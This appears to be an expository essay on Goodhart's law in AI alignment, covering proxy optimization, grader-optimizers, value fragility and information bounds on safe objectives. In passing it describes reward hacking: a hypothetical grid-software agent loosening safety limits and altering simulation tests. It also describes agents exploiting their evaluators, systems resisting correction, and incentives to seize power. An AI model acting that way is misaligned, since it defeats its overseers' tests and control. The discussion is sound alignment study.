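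If V is uniform and the error follows a power law, the correlation between V and the score turns negative among the options that pass the threshold. With a tail of 1/t², errors above x average 2x. An option with V = 0 needs an error of at least 10 to score above 10, so the V = 0 options that pass have an average error of 20 and an average score of 20. An option with V = 1 needs an error of at least 9, so the V = 1 options that pass have an average error of 18 and an average score of 19. As selection tightens, V rises, then falls sharply, and finally returns to the average it would have without selection.

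El-Mhamdi and Hoang warn that when V has a fixed upper limit and its overall correlation with U is 0.9, selecting more strictly than the top 49% may be counterproductive. A correlation of 0.99 lowers this threshold to 14%, and selecting the top 1% safely would take a correlation of 0.99995. These figures depend heavily on V's upper limit. When they gave V a power-law tail as well, though one thinner than the error's, harm began only at about the top four-millionth in their example. When V had the heavier tail, the correlation approached 1 at the top, so U became a better guide there than in general.

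A comment on *The Three Levels of Goodhart's Curse* observes that if the desired feature is bounded and the noise is not, the most promising options are mostly maximizing noise. They can still be the best options if the noise is light-tailed. Suppose the desired feature, V, is uniform between 0 and 1, and the score is V plus a standard normal error. If an option scores 5, at least 4 of those points come from error, but its expected V is nearly 0.8, compared with 0.5 for a random option.

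Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, redefined the terms mainly by what happens to V. In *benign* Goodhart, the correlation goes to zero but V still goes to its maximum. In *weak* Goodhart, V stays below some level short of its maximum. In *strong* Goodhart, V goes to its minimum. Heavy-tailed independent error can therefore produce strong Goodhart under the 2024 definition but weak Goodhart under the 2025 one.

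| V and its error | Expected V as selection tightens | 2024 term | 2025 term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal V, independent normal error | Rises without limit | Weak | Benign |
| Uniform V, independent exponential error | Levels off | Weak | Weak |
| Uniform V, independent power-law error | Rises, then returns to the average | Strong | Weak |
| Exponential V, power-law error that is largest when V is small | Falls to its minimum | Not covered | Strong |

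### When the error depends on the goal

Majka and El-Mhamdi's main aim was to drop the assumption of independence. They first let V and X be jointly normal with variances a and b and covariance c. For a high threshold m, the expected V of the selected options is then approximately

m · (a + c) / (a + b + 2c).

If V varies more than the error does (a > b), a + c is always positive, so more selection always raises V. They do not treat the opposite case, but the same expression covers it. With a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, V falls by 0.25 for each unit that U rises. A modest sample of ordinary options would reveal this, because U and V are negatively correlated over the whole range.

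Other kinds of dependence are harder to notice. Kwa and colleagues construct an example in which V is standard normal and the score is exact whenever V is outside the range from −1 to 1. Inside this range, the score has a normal error with a variance of 4, which is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of V. But extreme scores come almost entirely from mediocre options, because a large error is more likely than an equally large V. Kwa and colleagues say that expected V approaches 0 as the selection threshold rises. A direct calculation gives a limit of 1, because options near the top of the range need a slightly smaller error to pass the threshold. Either way, expected V stops growing, whereas it would grow without limit if the same error applied to every option.

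El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that heavy-tailed errors can drive expected V to minus infinity, even if the error has a mean of zero and the same variance at every level of V. In their construction, no option has a V above zero, and worse options have errors with heavier tails. The density of the error falls roughly as the fifth power of its size for the best options and as the fourth power for the worst. Strong selection favors options with very large errors, and here the worst options are the most likely to have them. The ten options in *Goodhart's Curse* are a small example of this, since the bad ones have noisier estimates.

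In Majka and El-Mhamdi's heavy-tailed example, V follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, and large errors are more likely when V is small. If the error has a tail of 1/t², options that score above 100 have an expected V of about 0.0001. An independent error with the same tail would leave V near its average of 1. With a lighter tail of 1/t³, the expected V at the same threshold falls to about 0.000001. A lighter tail therefore makes the result worse in this example when selection is this strict, so the tail's shape alone doesn't determine the outcome, which also depends on how the error varies with V.

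### Noise or a changed relationship

When the error is independent of V, options that pass a score threshold can't be worse on average than options picked at random. Whatever the error's distribution, an option with a higher V is at least as likely to pass as one with a lower V, because it needs a smaller boost from the error. The same reasoning applies to the highest-scoring of any number of draws. When El-Mhamdi and Hoang call optimization harmful in the independent case, they mean that V falls from a peak that milder selection would have reached.

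The optimizer's curse with equally reliable estimates and the results for independent normal error both concern regressional Goodhart, because V keeps rising with U. Independent heavy-tailed error is also noise, but it produces the pattern of extremal Goodhart, because V rises with U over the ordinary range and stops doing so beyond it. The outcome can be worse than a random pick only if the error depends on V. It did in the corner solutions, where the machine raised the score by taking resources from things people valued, so the error was largest where those things had run out.

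An error of this sort may involve no randomness. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a system that recommends content to a user whose tastes shift towards whatever the system shows. The proxy calculated the user's satisfaction correctly except that it gave the user's original taste ten times too much weight. Over 100,000 randomly drawn settings, the correlation between proxy and true satisfaction was 0.8. But the setting with the highest proxy score achieved a true satisfaction of 986, while the best setting achieved 56,539. Measuring the proxy more often would not have helped, since the error was the same every time.

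*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that strong Goodhart is a plausible default for general-purpose AI under continued optimization, and concludes that developers need to limit optimization. Human preferences are complex, so the error can grow along many dimensions that the proxy leaves out, and nobody can find out the shape of its tail in advance because nobody can write V down. This uncertainty is a good reason for caution, but it doesn't show that the tail is heavy, and the theorems the paper relies on cover only particular families of distributions.

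The tail also depends on how the system generates its options. There are finitely many texts of a given length, so their scores have a maximum and no infinite tail. In practice, the outcome depends on how errors are distributed over the range the search reaches.

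## Choosing the best plan according to an evaluator

A planning agent chooses from far more options than anyone could sample. With ten possible actions at each step, there are 1,000 three-step plans and 10²⁰ twenty-step plans. In 2022 Alex Turner and Garrett Baker argued that nobody should build an agent that searches a set like this for the highest-rated plan, because that plan's rating will probably be the result of an error by the evaluator. They also claimed that this design causes the problem, and that an agent with the right values would largely avoid it.

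### Why the highest-rated plan fools the evaluator

The running example is an AI whose designers want it to produce as many diamonds as possible. One part, the actor, proposes plans, and another, the grader, estimates how many diamonds each plan would yield. The number of plans grows exponentially with their length, so the designers can check only a tiny share of them. Some plans would get a very high estimate without producing many diamonds. The actor selects plans only for a high estimate, so it chooses one of these if it scores above every accurately graded plan. This is the optimizer's curse at its strongest, because the actor is in effect searching for the grader's largest mistake.

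The argument depends heavily on the claim that such plans exist for any grader people could build. Turner and Baker support this claim with examples. If the grader is a team of people with 5,000 years to study each plan, some long sequence of actions would impair the judgement of anyone who studied it and lead them to stop early and write down an enormous number. If the grader is a program that predicts how many diamonds will exist in 100 years, the winning plan might make diamonds that last just long enough to be counted, or exploit a flaw in the predictions. Turner was about 95% confident that nobody will train a grader that is secure against an actor of this kind, and about 90% confident even if the grader is reasonably smarter than the actor. These are personal estimates with no experimental support.

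Wei Dai, another writer on alignment, replied that he would spend the first 4,999 years carefully improving himself, then return an error for any plan he still could not judge safely. A grader that can refuse to answer gives the actor fewer ways to exploit it. Turner answered that this works only if the whole procedure is perfectly robust.

Turner and Baker expect the same failure with goals as simple as petting dogs, planting flowers or playing noughts and crosses, if a superintelligent actor searches a large space of real-world plans. A program can recognize every winning position in noughts and crosses, but the grader has to evaluate plans that cover everything the actor could do in the world, most of which has nothing to do with the board. If simple goals fail too, the complexity of human values can't be the cause. Yudkowsky's account of edge instantiation differs because it has complexity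 of value as a premise.

One reader objected that the argument proves too much. A grader could give a score of 1 to a single plan that the designer has written out in full, such as sitting on a chair and chewing gum in a particular way, and 0 to everything else. An argmax agent would then carry out that plan. Turner agreed and made a narrower claim, that nobody knows how to design an argmax agent that finds a real-world plan which does what its designers wanted and which they could not have specified themselves.

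### Wanting a high rating and wanting a good result

Turner calls an agent a grader-optimizer if the grader's output is the main or only thing it tries to increase. The term describes what motivates the agent, so training an agent with grades does not automatically produce one. The grader doesn't have to exist physically, since an agent could look for the plan that Albert Einstein would have rated most highly.

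Using a grader is also different from optimizing for its output. Someone who thinks of five ways to spend the day with his brother and picks the one that sounds most fun is just using a grader. He would be a grader-optimizer if his only goal were to find the plan he would rate as most fun.

Turner and Baker illustrate the difference with a mother who wants her son to take school seriously. She can make him a "value-child", who cares about working hard and behaving well, or an "evaluation-child", who cares about doing whatever she would evaluate as working hard and behaving well. Either child would study at first.

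The evaluation-child chooses plans by consulting his mental model of his mother. She has a crush on his gym teacher, so plans that put him near the teacher score slightly too high, and he starts to spend time near the teacher at the expense of his work. Once he is far more intelligent, he examines the model itself and finds that drawing certain scribbles on a blackboard with his head tilted 63 degrees to the left makes the model output 10 million instead of the usual 8 or 9. The value-child has no reason to look for the scribbles, because drawing them isn't hard work.

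*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) applies a similar distinction to helper models, which train or check a main AI system. The main system is more likely to exploit a helper if developers optimize the main system for the helper's output. It is less likely to if its goal has little to do with that output, as when the helper inspects the main system's internal workings. The risk also grows with the main system's ability and the computing power it has for developing an exploit. By this account, a grader-optimizer is the worst case, because its entire goal is the grader's output.

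In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*, Turner calls robust grading "unnecessary, extremely hard, and unnatural". An agent that cares only about how many diamonds a very intelligent person would expect a plan to produce does not care about diamonds. He argues that designers who want diamonds should try to make the agent care about diamonds directly.

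### Values as influences on decisions

In his follow-up posts, Turner describes a value as something that influences decisions in certain situations, and he calls these influences shards. A person who values candy might reach for it on seeing it, plan to get some when hungry, and salivate on hearing the word. If they stopped salivating, or their hunger threshold moved, they would still value candy. Similarly, a student who cares slightly more about grades may practise exam technique, and one who cares slightly more about learning may forget a quiz because of a physics book, but both will probably do well at school.

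Turner concludes that values can work without being exactly right. An error in one of these influences changes some decisions, but nothing in the agent searches for the situation where the error does the most damage. He adds that there may be nothing to maximize, because a liking for candy is a set of dispositions and does not assign a number to every possible future. Someone who searched for whatever most strongly activated the relevant part of the brain would probably find a strange stimulus rather than candy.

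He sketches a planner of this sort in code. It starts with an empty plan, and a generative model suggests five changes. The agent predicts how many diamonds each change would lead to, accepts one that raises the predicted number, and asks for more suggestions. The agent can also choose how to plan. If it wants diamonds and knows its estimates are fallible, it can predict that searching for the most impressive-looking plan would return a misleading one, so it has a reason to think about better ways of making diamonds instead.

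Turner accepts that such an agent can still make serious mistakes. In an example that another commenter put to him, the value-child reads some popular neuroscience, decides that surgery would make him less distracted, and asks a friend to operate on his brain. He overestimates his chance of surviving, so he rates the plan too highly. But he would want to avoid this error if he knew about it, while the evaluation-child looks for errors that raise his score.

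### Whose judgement counts as an error

Alignment researcher Steven Byrnes replied that the conflict remains. Suppose a programmer tries to make an AI value diamonds, but its concept of a diamond differs slightly from hers. If the AI finds a clever way to make things that fit only its own concept, she will see it as exploiting a loophole, even though it is making many diamonds by its own standards. Having the AI avoid adversarial inputs to its values doesn't protect her, because the AI itself judges which inputs are adversarial. Turner attributed the disagreement to unclear writing and added a distinction between using a grader and being motivated by its output. This clarifies the definition, but it doesn't stop the AI from making things the programmer wouldn't count as diamonds.

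*Do the safety properties of powerful AI systems need to be adversarially robust?*, an online discussion, calls these objects "Liemonds". One contributor describes an agent with three networks. The first predicts how the world will respond to actions, the second suggests promising actions, and the third estimates the value of the resulting states. A tree search combines them and picks the action with the best estimated outcome. If the value network overrates Liemonds, this contributor argues, the search will look for ways to make them.

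Another contributor answers that the agent could search for such flaws but would not necessarily do so. It learned its planning habits in situations where thinking about diamonds led to diamonds, so it has no particular reason to probe its own concept for loopholes. The first contributor replies that a new environment may offer kinds of Liemond that did not exist in training, and that training might correct the value network each time the agent finds a loophole but not discourage the habit of trying odd shortcuts. The second contributor expects that habit to lose influence to other habits that earn more reward.

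Nobody in the discussion tests either prediction. But a search can find a loophole without aiming at one. If Liemonds are cheaper to make and the agent counts them as diamonds, a planner that compares costs will prefer them as soon as it considers them. The agent's good intentions make this less likely only if they keep it from considering Liemonds, or if it recognizes that Liemonds aren't what it wants.

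### How the right values get there

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, objected that the comparison between the two children assumes the mother succeeded with one of them. She might instead produce an "almost-value-child", who values challenges that require hard work and so enrols in harder and harder courses and gets worse and worse grades. Likewise, trainers might reward an AI for making pictures of diamonds because they mistake them for real ones, and later find that it values the pictures. In Shah's view, both designs are dangerous if strong selection favours something slightly different from what people want. Choosing between them requires comparing the size of the likely errors.

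Turner does suggest a method, rewarding a pretrained model when it collects diamonds, though he says open questions remain. He also argues that the two kinds of error differ in more than size. Superintelligent versions of someone fanatical about pink diamonds and someone fanatical about white ones would both still make diamonds, while an AI that cared about evaluations of diamonds would not. This is a good reason to think some errors in a value are harmless, but it doesn't show that training would produce harmless ones.

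Shah sees one advantage in having an agent pursue evaluations. If people have not yet decided whether they prefer diamonds or sapphires, the evaluator can rate highest the plans that help them decide. Trainers who instil the value directly have to choose which stones to reward.

Shah also questioned whether the definition of grader optimization separates the two designs. Turner's sample planner keeps changes that raise the predicted number of diamonds, which looks a lot like optimizing a grader's output. Turner offered several definitions but judged none of them sufficient. His more concrete answer was that rewarding an agent for making diamonds teaches it to generate ideas about diamonds, while rewarding it for a high output from a diamond-grader teaches it to generate ideas about the grader. Shah replied that any safety advantage then comes from the training history, which Turner's comparison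 of the two designs had left out.

### Whether planning can do without a wide search

Other readers doubted that developers could give up the search. One argued that if planning works well, people will build systems that plan, and researchers will have to make those systems safe. Dai added that an AI that doesn't argmax would lose a fair competition to one that does.

Turner replied that he objects to argmax over all plans, not to planning. An agent that considers every plan must spend effort defending its own judgement against the worst of them, and would do better to leave large parts of the plan space unexplored. He says he usually considers at most three plans.

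Dai pointed out that people who plan this way still fall for scams and invent destructive ideologies. An AI that matched a whole society's combined thinking might have to search as much as the society does, and could run into as many dangerous ideas. Turner attributed most of the human cases to other people who design ideas to win converts, while Dai thought many came from people sincerely trying to answer hard questions.

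Another commenter suggested that practical planners use softmax, which chooses each plan with a probability that rises exponentially with its score. This doesn't help much if a misleading plan scores far enough above the rest. Suppose a billion plans are accurately scored at 9 and one misleading plan scores 30. If each plan's probability is proportional to e raised to its score, the planner picks the misleading plan 57% of the time.

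### What the argument needs

The plan-search argument needs three conditions:

- **Wide search.** The agent's search covers enough plans to include one that fools the evaluator.
- **Exploitable errors.** Some bad plan scores higher than the best honest plan.
- **Choice by evaluation alone.** Nothing else affects the decision, such as a habit, a restriction on the kinds of plan allowed, or doubt about a suspiciously high score.

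A planner that considers only three ordinary plans does not search widely. Suppose that one plan in a billion fools the evaluator. About 100 billion of the 10²⁰ twenty-step plans then do so, but three plans drawn at random have only a three-in-a-billion chance of including one. The planner may use the same evaluator and still choose purely by score, but it is safe because it almost never considers a plan that fools the evaluator.

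Shah pointed out that this protection depends on where the three plans come from. If developers trained the plan generator to score well with the same evaluator, much of the search for high-scoring plans has already happened during training. If this raises the share of misleading plans to one in 100, a set of three would include at least one misleading plan about 3% of the time, and a set of 300 would about 95% of the time.

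Turner's sample planner compares only five changes at a time, but it can also search widely over many rounds because each change builds on the ones before it. The resulting plan may be one that the generative model would never have produced in a single step.

Suggestions that imitate existing behaviour are safer in this respect if that behaviour was harmless. A contributor to *Do the safety properties of powerful AI systems need to be adversarially robust?* gives the example of Gato, a DeepMind model with no planning module. Gato learned to imitate recorded behaviour, much of it from other AI agents. The contributor would largely trust it if nobody fed it adversarial inputs, but expects such a model to have trouble handling new tasks or exceeding human abilities.

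| Agent | Wide search | Exploitable errors | Choice by evaluation alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive planner with an imperfect evaluator | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Planner that scores three ordinary plans | No | Yes | Yes |
| The same planner, with suggestions trained on the evaluator | Partly, in training | Yes | Yes |
| Program that searches every line of play in noughts and crosses | Yes | No | Yes |
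| Expected-utility maximizer, by definition | Not implied | Not implied | Yes |

Expected-utility maximization implies that the agent chooses solely by evaluating its options, but it doesn't imply a wide search or errors in the evaluation. The walker deciding whether to take an umbrella compared just two acts. The assumption of a wide search comes from idealized models such as AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every possible sequence of actions. A utility function could in principle match V exactly, and errors arise because V is difficult to write down or teach.

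An expected-utility maximizer with limited time may have a reason to avoid a wide search, because searching is itself an act with an expected result. Vivek Hebbar, a commenter on Turner's posts, imagines asking an evaluator to rate the plan "search widely and take whatever you rate highest". Suppose an agent expects to make 100 diamonds by choosing among three familiar methods. It knows that searching a billion plans would turn up one rated at a million diamonds, but that such plans usually result from errors and yield ten diamonds on average. The agent then maximizes expected diamonds by choosing among the familiar methods.

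This reasoning works only for errors that the agent would regard as errors. Charles Foster, who took part in the same debate, divides an evaluator into one part that predicts a plan's outcome and another that scores the outcome. A plan that exploits an error in the predictor produces fewer diamonds than the agent expected, so an agent that cares about diamonds has a reason to guard against it. But if the scoring part counts Liemonds as diamonds, a plan that produces Liemonds succeeds by the agent's own standard. The agent has no reason to narrow its search, and better planning leads it to make more Liemonds.

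## Whether slightly wrong values lead to bad futures under strong optimization

An agent that counts Liemonds as diamonds might still fill the world with diamonds, or it might make none. Value fragility is the claim that strongly optimizing for slightly wrong values typically leads to the loss of nearly everything worthwhile.

Yudkowsky argued in *Value is Fragile* (2009) that the future will contain "almost nothing of worth" unless the goal system shaping it inherits human morals in detail. Each of his examples removes one thing from an otherwise complete set of human values. An agent without boredom would find the best possible experience and replay it forever. An agent that valued feelings but not what they are about would produce the feeling of helping a friend without there being a friend to help. An agent that did not value conscious experience might make real discoveries with nobody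 there to enjoy them, though Yudkowsky is unsure whether this is possible. He claims that more than one such omission, though not necessarily every one, would remove almost all of the future's value.

The boredom example assumes the agent maximizes. Yudkowsky thinks most expected-utility maximizers would explore only as long as it is worthwhile, then repeat the best option they have found. An agent without boredom that instead picked at random among its thousand best experiences would have a more varied future.

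People also disagree about whether these futures would be worthless. In *An even deeper atheism*, Joe Carlsmith (2024) mentions friends who would accept endless repetition of the best experiences, or happy lives with no contact with reality. By Yudkowsky's standard, a future that realized their ideals would have almost no value.

### Learned values and learned faces

In 2019 the researcher Katja Grace questioned whether small errors do this much damage. She pointed out that the usual examples involve someone writing down human values by hand and leaving something out entirely, like describing a face and forgetting the nostrils. A system that learns from examples makes different mistakes, and its imperfect version of a face usually still looks very much like a face. She guessed that learned values would lose much less of what matters than values written by hand.

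Learning makes obvious omissions less likely, but Yudkowsky's reply to Hibbard applies here too. If every happy life in the data belongs to a conscious person, the data don't show whether a convincing but unconscious imitation would be worth as much.

The comparison with faces also depends on whether someone uses the learned model to sample or to maximize. An image generator samples, so if people would reject 1% of its faces, ten samples will all be acceptable about 90% of the time. Maximizing means searching for the image that scores highest on a classifier that rates how face-like images are. There are about 10²⁴⁰⁸² possible greyscale images of 100 by 100 pixels with 256 shades. If even one image that isn't a face outscores every real face, a complete search will return a non-face, even though a good generator would almost never produce it.

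Anh Nguyen, Jason Yosinski and Jeff Clune ran searches of this kind on the image classifiers of 2015. They found images that looked to people like static or abstract patterns, but that the classifiers labelled as familiar objects with more than 99% confidence. They used evolutionary search and gradient ascent, which don't examine every image, so the failure did not require finding the highest-scoring image.

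Generators now produce faces that people often mistake for photographs, as one would expect from Grace's argument. Maximizing a classifier's score now also tends to produce recognizable images, though often distorted ones, if developers train the classifier to withstand small adversarial changes. The 2015 result is therefore evidence about classifiers trained in the ordinary way, and weaker evidence about learned concepts in general.

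Rohin Shah attributed such failures to limited data. He expected that a network trained on richer images, touch and perhaps sound, and able to act and observe the results, would form concepts much closer to human ones. The alignment researcher John Wentworth agreed that this would work for concepts like trees, but not for values. He argued that a system needs a concept of trees to predict what it will see, but could predict the world without attributing values to anyone. He added that values also cover situations that never arise, so a system can learn less about them from observation.

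Shah was predicting what will happen, while Wentworth wanted a guarantee, like an engineer who won't build the world's longest bridge based only on past bridges. Both could be right, because learned values might turn out to be close enough even if nobody can verify this for a particular system before running it.

### Which errors count as small

Whether value is fragile depends on how one measures the size of an error. Suppose that U is within ε of V for every option. Let x be the option with the highest U and y the option with the highest V. Then

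V(x) ≥ U(x) − ε ≥ U(y) − ε ≥ V(y) − 2ε.

If a proxy is never off by more than 1 point on a scale from 0 to 100, the option it scores highest is at most 2 points worse than the best option, however many options there are and however hard the search. A proxy can ruin the outcome only if it is far off for some options. Wentworth concludes that Goodhart problems are failures of generalization, in which a proxy is accurate where people checked it and badly wrong elsewhere.

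Yudkowsky sometimes measures errors in the description instead. In a passage that Carlsmith quotes, he imagines an exact 1,000-byte definition of worthwhile happiness and claims that the value an AI creates with it falls off rapidly as someone alters the definition. Changing one byte might turn a plus sign into a minus and reverse the goal, while changing another might alter the last digit of a constant and make no noticeable difference. The size of an edit to the text, or of a change inside a neural network, is therefore a poor guide to how far U is from V. Wentworth argues that nobody knows which measure of distance is relevant.

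The direction of an error matters as well as its size. Wentworth sketches this by approximating V near the best possible world as

V ≈ V_max − ½ Σᵢ λᵢdᵢ²,

where dᵢ is how far the world is from the best one in direction i, and λᵢ is how much people care about that direction. A displacement of 0.1 costs 0.5 if λ is 100, but only 0.00005 if λ is 0.01. Value can be fragile in a few directions and robust in all the others. Wentworth says the sketch has many problems, and it applies only near the best world, whereas a maximizer with the wrong values may end up far from it.

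Turner, in a review of the debate, describes fragility as a measure of how much the value of the outcome changes when the motives of the important actors change slightly and everything else works as before. Fragility therefore depends on the rest of the situation, including how strongly the system optimizes. The same flawed picture of human values might be disastrous in an expected-utility maximizer and tolerable in a system that optimizes mildly. Two people need not disagree about human values to disagree about whether value is fragile. Someone who imagines a single maximizer in control of the world will call it fragile, but someone who imagines many limited AI services under supervision may not.

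Wentworth preferred to separate the question from any particular scenario. He would ask which changes to V keep the best reachable world under the changed V close to the best reachable world under the original. One answer could then apply to many scenarios. But this compares only the best worlds, so it does not settle what happens when a system stops well short of the maximum.

### Time to correct a mistake

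Grace also objected that the argument assumes an AI that takes over suddenly and keeps its values forever. If AI systems instead gain influence gradually and people can still change them, the outcome depends on whether people correct them as fast as their influence grows. She noted that companies, political processes and individuals already pursue goals that differ from humanity's, and that laws and social pressure restrain them.

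A comment on *Value is Fragile* makes a similar point with a telephone number. Someone who hears all twelve digits before writing them down from memory will probably make a mistake. Writing down each digit on hearing it, with the chance to ask for a repeat, is much more reliable, even though one wrong digit ruins the number either way.

Shah likewise thought that freezing an AI's learned values and then greatly increasing its abilities was reasonably likely to go badly, but he expected a real system to keep learning. One reply to Grace was that some systems might resist correction. If a system behaves well in training only because it is pursuing some other goal, training no longer pushes that goal towards the intended values, so there is no reason to expect the two to be close. The error may then be large from the start, so the argument is no longer about fragility.

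### Reflection and extreme optimization

Carlsmith looked for a general argument behind the examples, and extremal Goodhart came closest. If the correlation between U and V breaks down completely in the far larger space that a powerful optimizer searches, the option with the highest U is worth no more, on average, than one picked at random. A random arrangement of matter contains little that people value. Carlsmith says the argument is not airtight, because it doesn't explain when or why the correlation fails.

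Independent heavy-tailed errors would produce this return to the average, but independent normal errors would not. A small difference between two sets of values doesn't establish which kind of error applies.

The argument also seems to apply to people. A classical utilitarian wants as much happiness as possible, and a negative utilitarian wants as little suffering as possible. They agree about most everyday cases, but if each could rearrange the universe, the first might fill it with bliss and the second might leave it empty. Carlsmith asks why most people wouldn't be as dangerous to each other as a paperclip maximizer is to all of them. He still expects that many people would create a far better future than a paperclip maximizer would. If he is right, the general argument proves too much, because some differences in values don't lead to bad futures even under strong optimization.

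Later in 2024 Carlsmith separated several claims that people tend to run together:

- **Fragility.** If two agents would have slightly different values after careful reflection, a future intensely optimized for one agent's values is worth little by the other's.
- **Failure to converge.** Two agents who start with slightly different psychological profiles end up with different values after reflection.
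- **Extreme optimization.** Capable agents with advanced technology will in fact optimize as intensely as the fragility claim requires.

Even if value is fragile, somewhat different starting points would do no harm if people all reached the same values through reflection, which they might. Carlsmith's best guess is that slightly different versions of one person would often converge. He offers no evidence for this beyond his own judgement, and he notes that the notion of reflection is unclear.

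Fragility also fails for some pairs of values. An agent that wants at least one paperclip will be fully satisfied with a universe built by an agent that wants as many as possible, but not vice versa. Fragility can also fail when one agent gives some weight to what the other cares about, though how much this helps depends on the shape of the utility function. Suppose agent A divides resources between its own goals and B's, with weights of 0.99 and 0.01. If both terms are linear, A gives B nothing. If both are logarithmic, A gives B 1% of the resources, which may be plenty if B's goals require little but far too little if they require a whole galaxy.

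Carlsmith also questions whether the optimization has to be extreme. He thinks fragility requires somewhat extreme optimization when the values are similar, though he leaves open how extreme. He gives the example of two AIs that both try to be helpful, harmless and honest, one of which has a slightly distorted idea of what these words mean. They will mostly do the same things in ordinary situations, and will diverge only over unusual options of the kind that only a wide or intense search reaches. When the values are very different, as with human values and paperclips, mild optimization seems to be enough, because even mild optimization for paperclips produces very little that people want.

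He doubts that capable agents must optimize this way. An AI might care about several things at once, care only about the near future, follow rules as well as pursue outcomes, or get 99% of what it wants from a small amount of resources. That last AI could still have a reason to seize power if doing so took almost no effort or risk, because a strict maximizer would take even the remaining 1%. That incentive therefore doesn't depend on fragility. Fragility matters more when a takeover might fail, because an AI that sees a future run by humans as nearly worthless has less to lose by trying.

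### How much information a safe objective needs

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) turns the claim into a theorem about information. In its model, a designer has a true objective V, which gives each outcome a value between −1 and 1. The designer fixes a proxy U in advance, and an agent then learns exactly how the world works and chooses the policy with the highest expected U. Both V and U are consequentialist, meaning that they score only outcomes, so the model excludes objectives that score actions directly, as when a system learns to imitate people.

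Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe by comparing two kinds of ignorance. In the first, an agent chooses a policy without knowing anything about the world or about V, like a robot controlled by an untrained network, which will probably fall over and lie there. The best expected V from such a policy is the *contemporary value*, roughly what people have before they deploy any AI. In the second, an agent knows the world perfectly but optimizes a reward function that contains no information about V. The best expected V here is the *primordial value*. It is close to zero in the cases they have in mind, because a very capable agent with an arbitrary goal would rearrange the world into something nobody wants.

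Performance is catastrophic if it falls below a threshold between these levels. The threshold can be as high as the contemporary value, in which case any outcome worse than what people already had counts as a catastrophe.

One example is a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. If it does nothing, or makes random changes that reviewers reject, the grid runs as before. Suppose its proxy rewards fewer outages and success in periodic simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them and alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. These changes endanger the grid, and the agent needs considerable skill to make them.

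Theorem 1 gives the least information that U must contain about V if expected performance is to reach the threshold:

I(V; U) ≥ (1/p) · D(s‖b),

where

D(s‖b) = s · log₂(s/b) + (1 − s) · log₂[(1 − s)/(1 − b)].

Here I(V; U) is the mutual information between V and U. Any fixed-length message from which the agent could construct U must be at least this long. The safety threshold is s. The baseline term b is the primordial value plus half the standard deviation of the true value obtained when optimizing an uninformed reward. Each outcome has some chance, averaged over possible worlds, that a capable agent could bring it about if it tried, and the attainability p is the highest of these chances.

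A simplified case explains the form of the bound. Suppose that one outcome in 1,000 is safe, that each outcome has one of a million labels, and that only outcomes with one particular label will turn out to be attainable. The designer has to fix U without knowing which label that is. The agent will take the highest-scoring attainable outcome, so U has to give a safe outcome the highest score within each label. Identifying a safe outcome for certain takes about ten bits, and being right half the time takes about four. Because the values of different outcomes are independent, information about one label doesn't help with the others, so the designer needs about four million bits to be right half the time.

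In the theorem's notation, the same numbers are s = 0.5, b = 0.001 and p = 0.000001. Then D is 0.5 × log₂ 500 + 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.999), or 3.98 bits, and the bound is about 4 million bits. That is half a megabyte, roughly the size of a novel in plain text. If the designer supplied this information by judging which of two outcomes is better, each answer would give at most one bit, so the designer would need to give at least 4 million answers, which is a lot of work but possible.

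| Baseline term b | Attainability p | Least information, with s = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.5 kilobytes |
| 0.001 | 1 in 1 million | 0.5 megabytes |
| 0.000001 | 1 in 1 million | 1.1 megabytes |
| 0.001 | 1 in 1 billion | 0.5 gigabytes |
| 0.001 | 1 in 1 trillion | 500 gigabytes |

Making b a thousand times smaller slightly more than doubles the bound, while making p a thousand times smaller multiplies it by a thousand. The bound becomes prohibitive only under harsher assumptions, chiefly that any given outcome is very unlikely to be attainable. Even a modest bound is only a minimum, so a designer who supplies half a megabyte of information about V has no assurance that U is safe.

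Marklund and colleagues make harsher assumptions for the coding agent. They suggest that specifying a single outcome, a complete record of future prompts, data and logs, might take terabytes, and that a designer would have to specify millions or billions of them. But the bound depends on how much information about V is needed to identify a safe outcome, which can be much less than a full description of one. If one record in 1,000 is safe, ten bits are enough, however long the records are. Identification would take a terabyte only if one outcome in 2 to the power of 8 trillion were safe.

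### What the independence assumption rules out

Theorem 1 assumes that V assigns values to different outcomes independently, so two futures that differ by one log entry are as unrelated in value as any other two. It also assumes that knowing which outcomes are attainable doesn't help identify which are good. Under these conditions, learning the value of one outcome doesn't help predict the value of another. Learning about faces, by contrast, works because similar images usually deserve similar labels. The theorem therefore cannot settle Grace's challenge, because its assumptions rule out the kind of generalization her argument relies on.

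Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and reduce it in Theorem 2. They divide outcomes into known groups. All outcomes in a group have the same value, and values are independent between groups. The bound keeps its form, but p is now the chance of reaching at least one outcome in a group. They argue that this chance may be no higher than before, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable in the same circumstances. In the extreme case, an agent can reach either every outcome in a group or none.

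The bound is far lower if attainability varies within groups. Suppose that each group contains a million outcomes, each independently attainable with a probability of one in a million. The chance that a group has at least one attainable outcome is then 63%, and the bound drops from 4 million bits to 6.3 bits. Real cases presumably lie between these two, but the theorem doesn't determine where. It also allows no generalization from one group to another, so an agent that had learned that blackouts are bad in one city would know nothing about blackouts in the next. The paper leaves richer forms of generalization to future work.

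### Limited capability and Goldilocks' Law

Theorem 3, which the paper calls Goldilocks' Law, concerns an agent that optimizes less strongly. It maximizes λ times expected U minus the KL divergence from a base policy, rather than U alone. The base policy picks at random among the best uninformed policies. A small λ keeps the agent close to the base policy, and a larger λ means more optimization pressure. Under the theorem, if the designer can supply any information at all, however little, some proxy and some positive λ give an expected V above the contemporary value. The main condition is that some of the uninformed policies sometimes turn out better than others.

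Suppose the base policy picks each of 1,000 policies with equal probability. Of these, 500 have a true value of 0.4 and 499 have a true value of 0.6, and the proxy scores all of them correctly. The last has a true value of −1, but the proxy scores it 1. The agent chooses each policy with probability proportional to e^(λ × proxy score).

| λ | Expected V |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.53 |
| 10 | 0.44 |
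| 20 | −0.77 |
| No limit | −1 |

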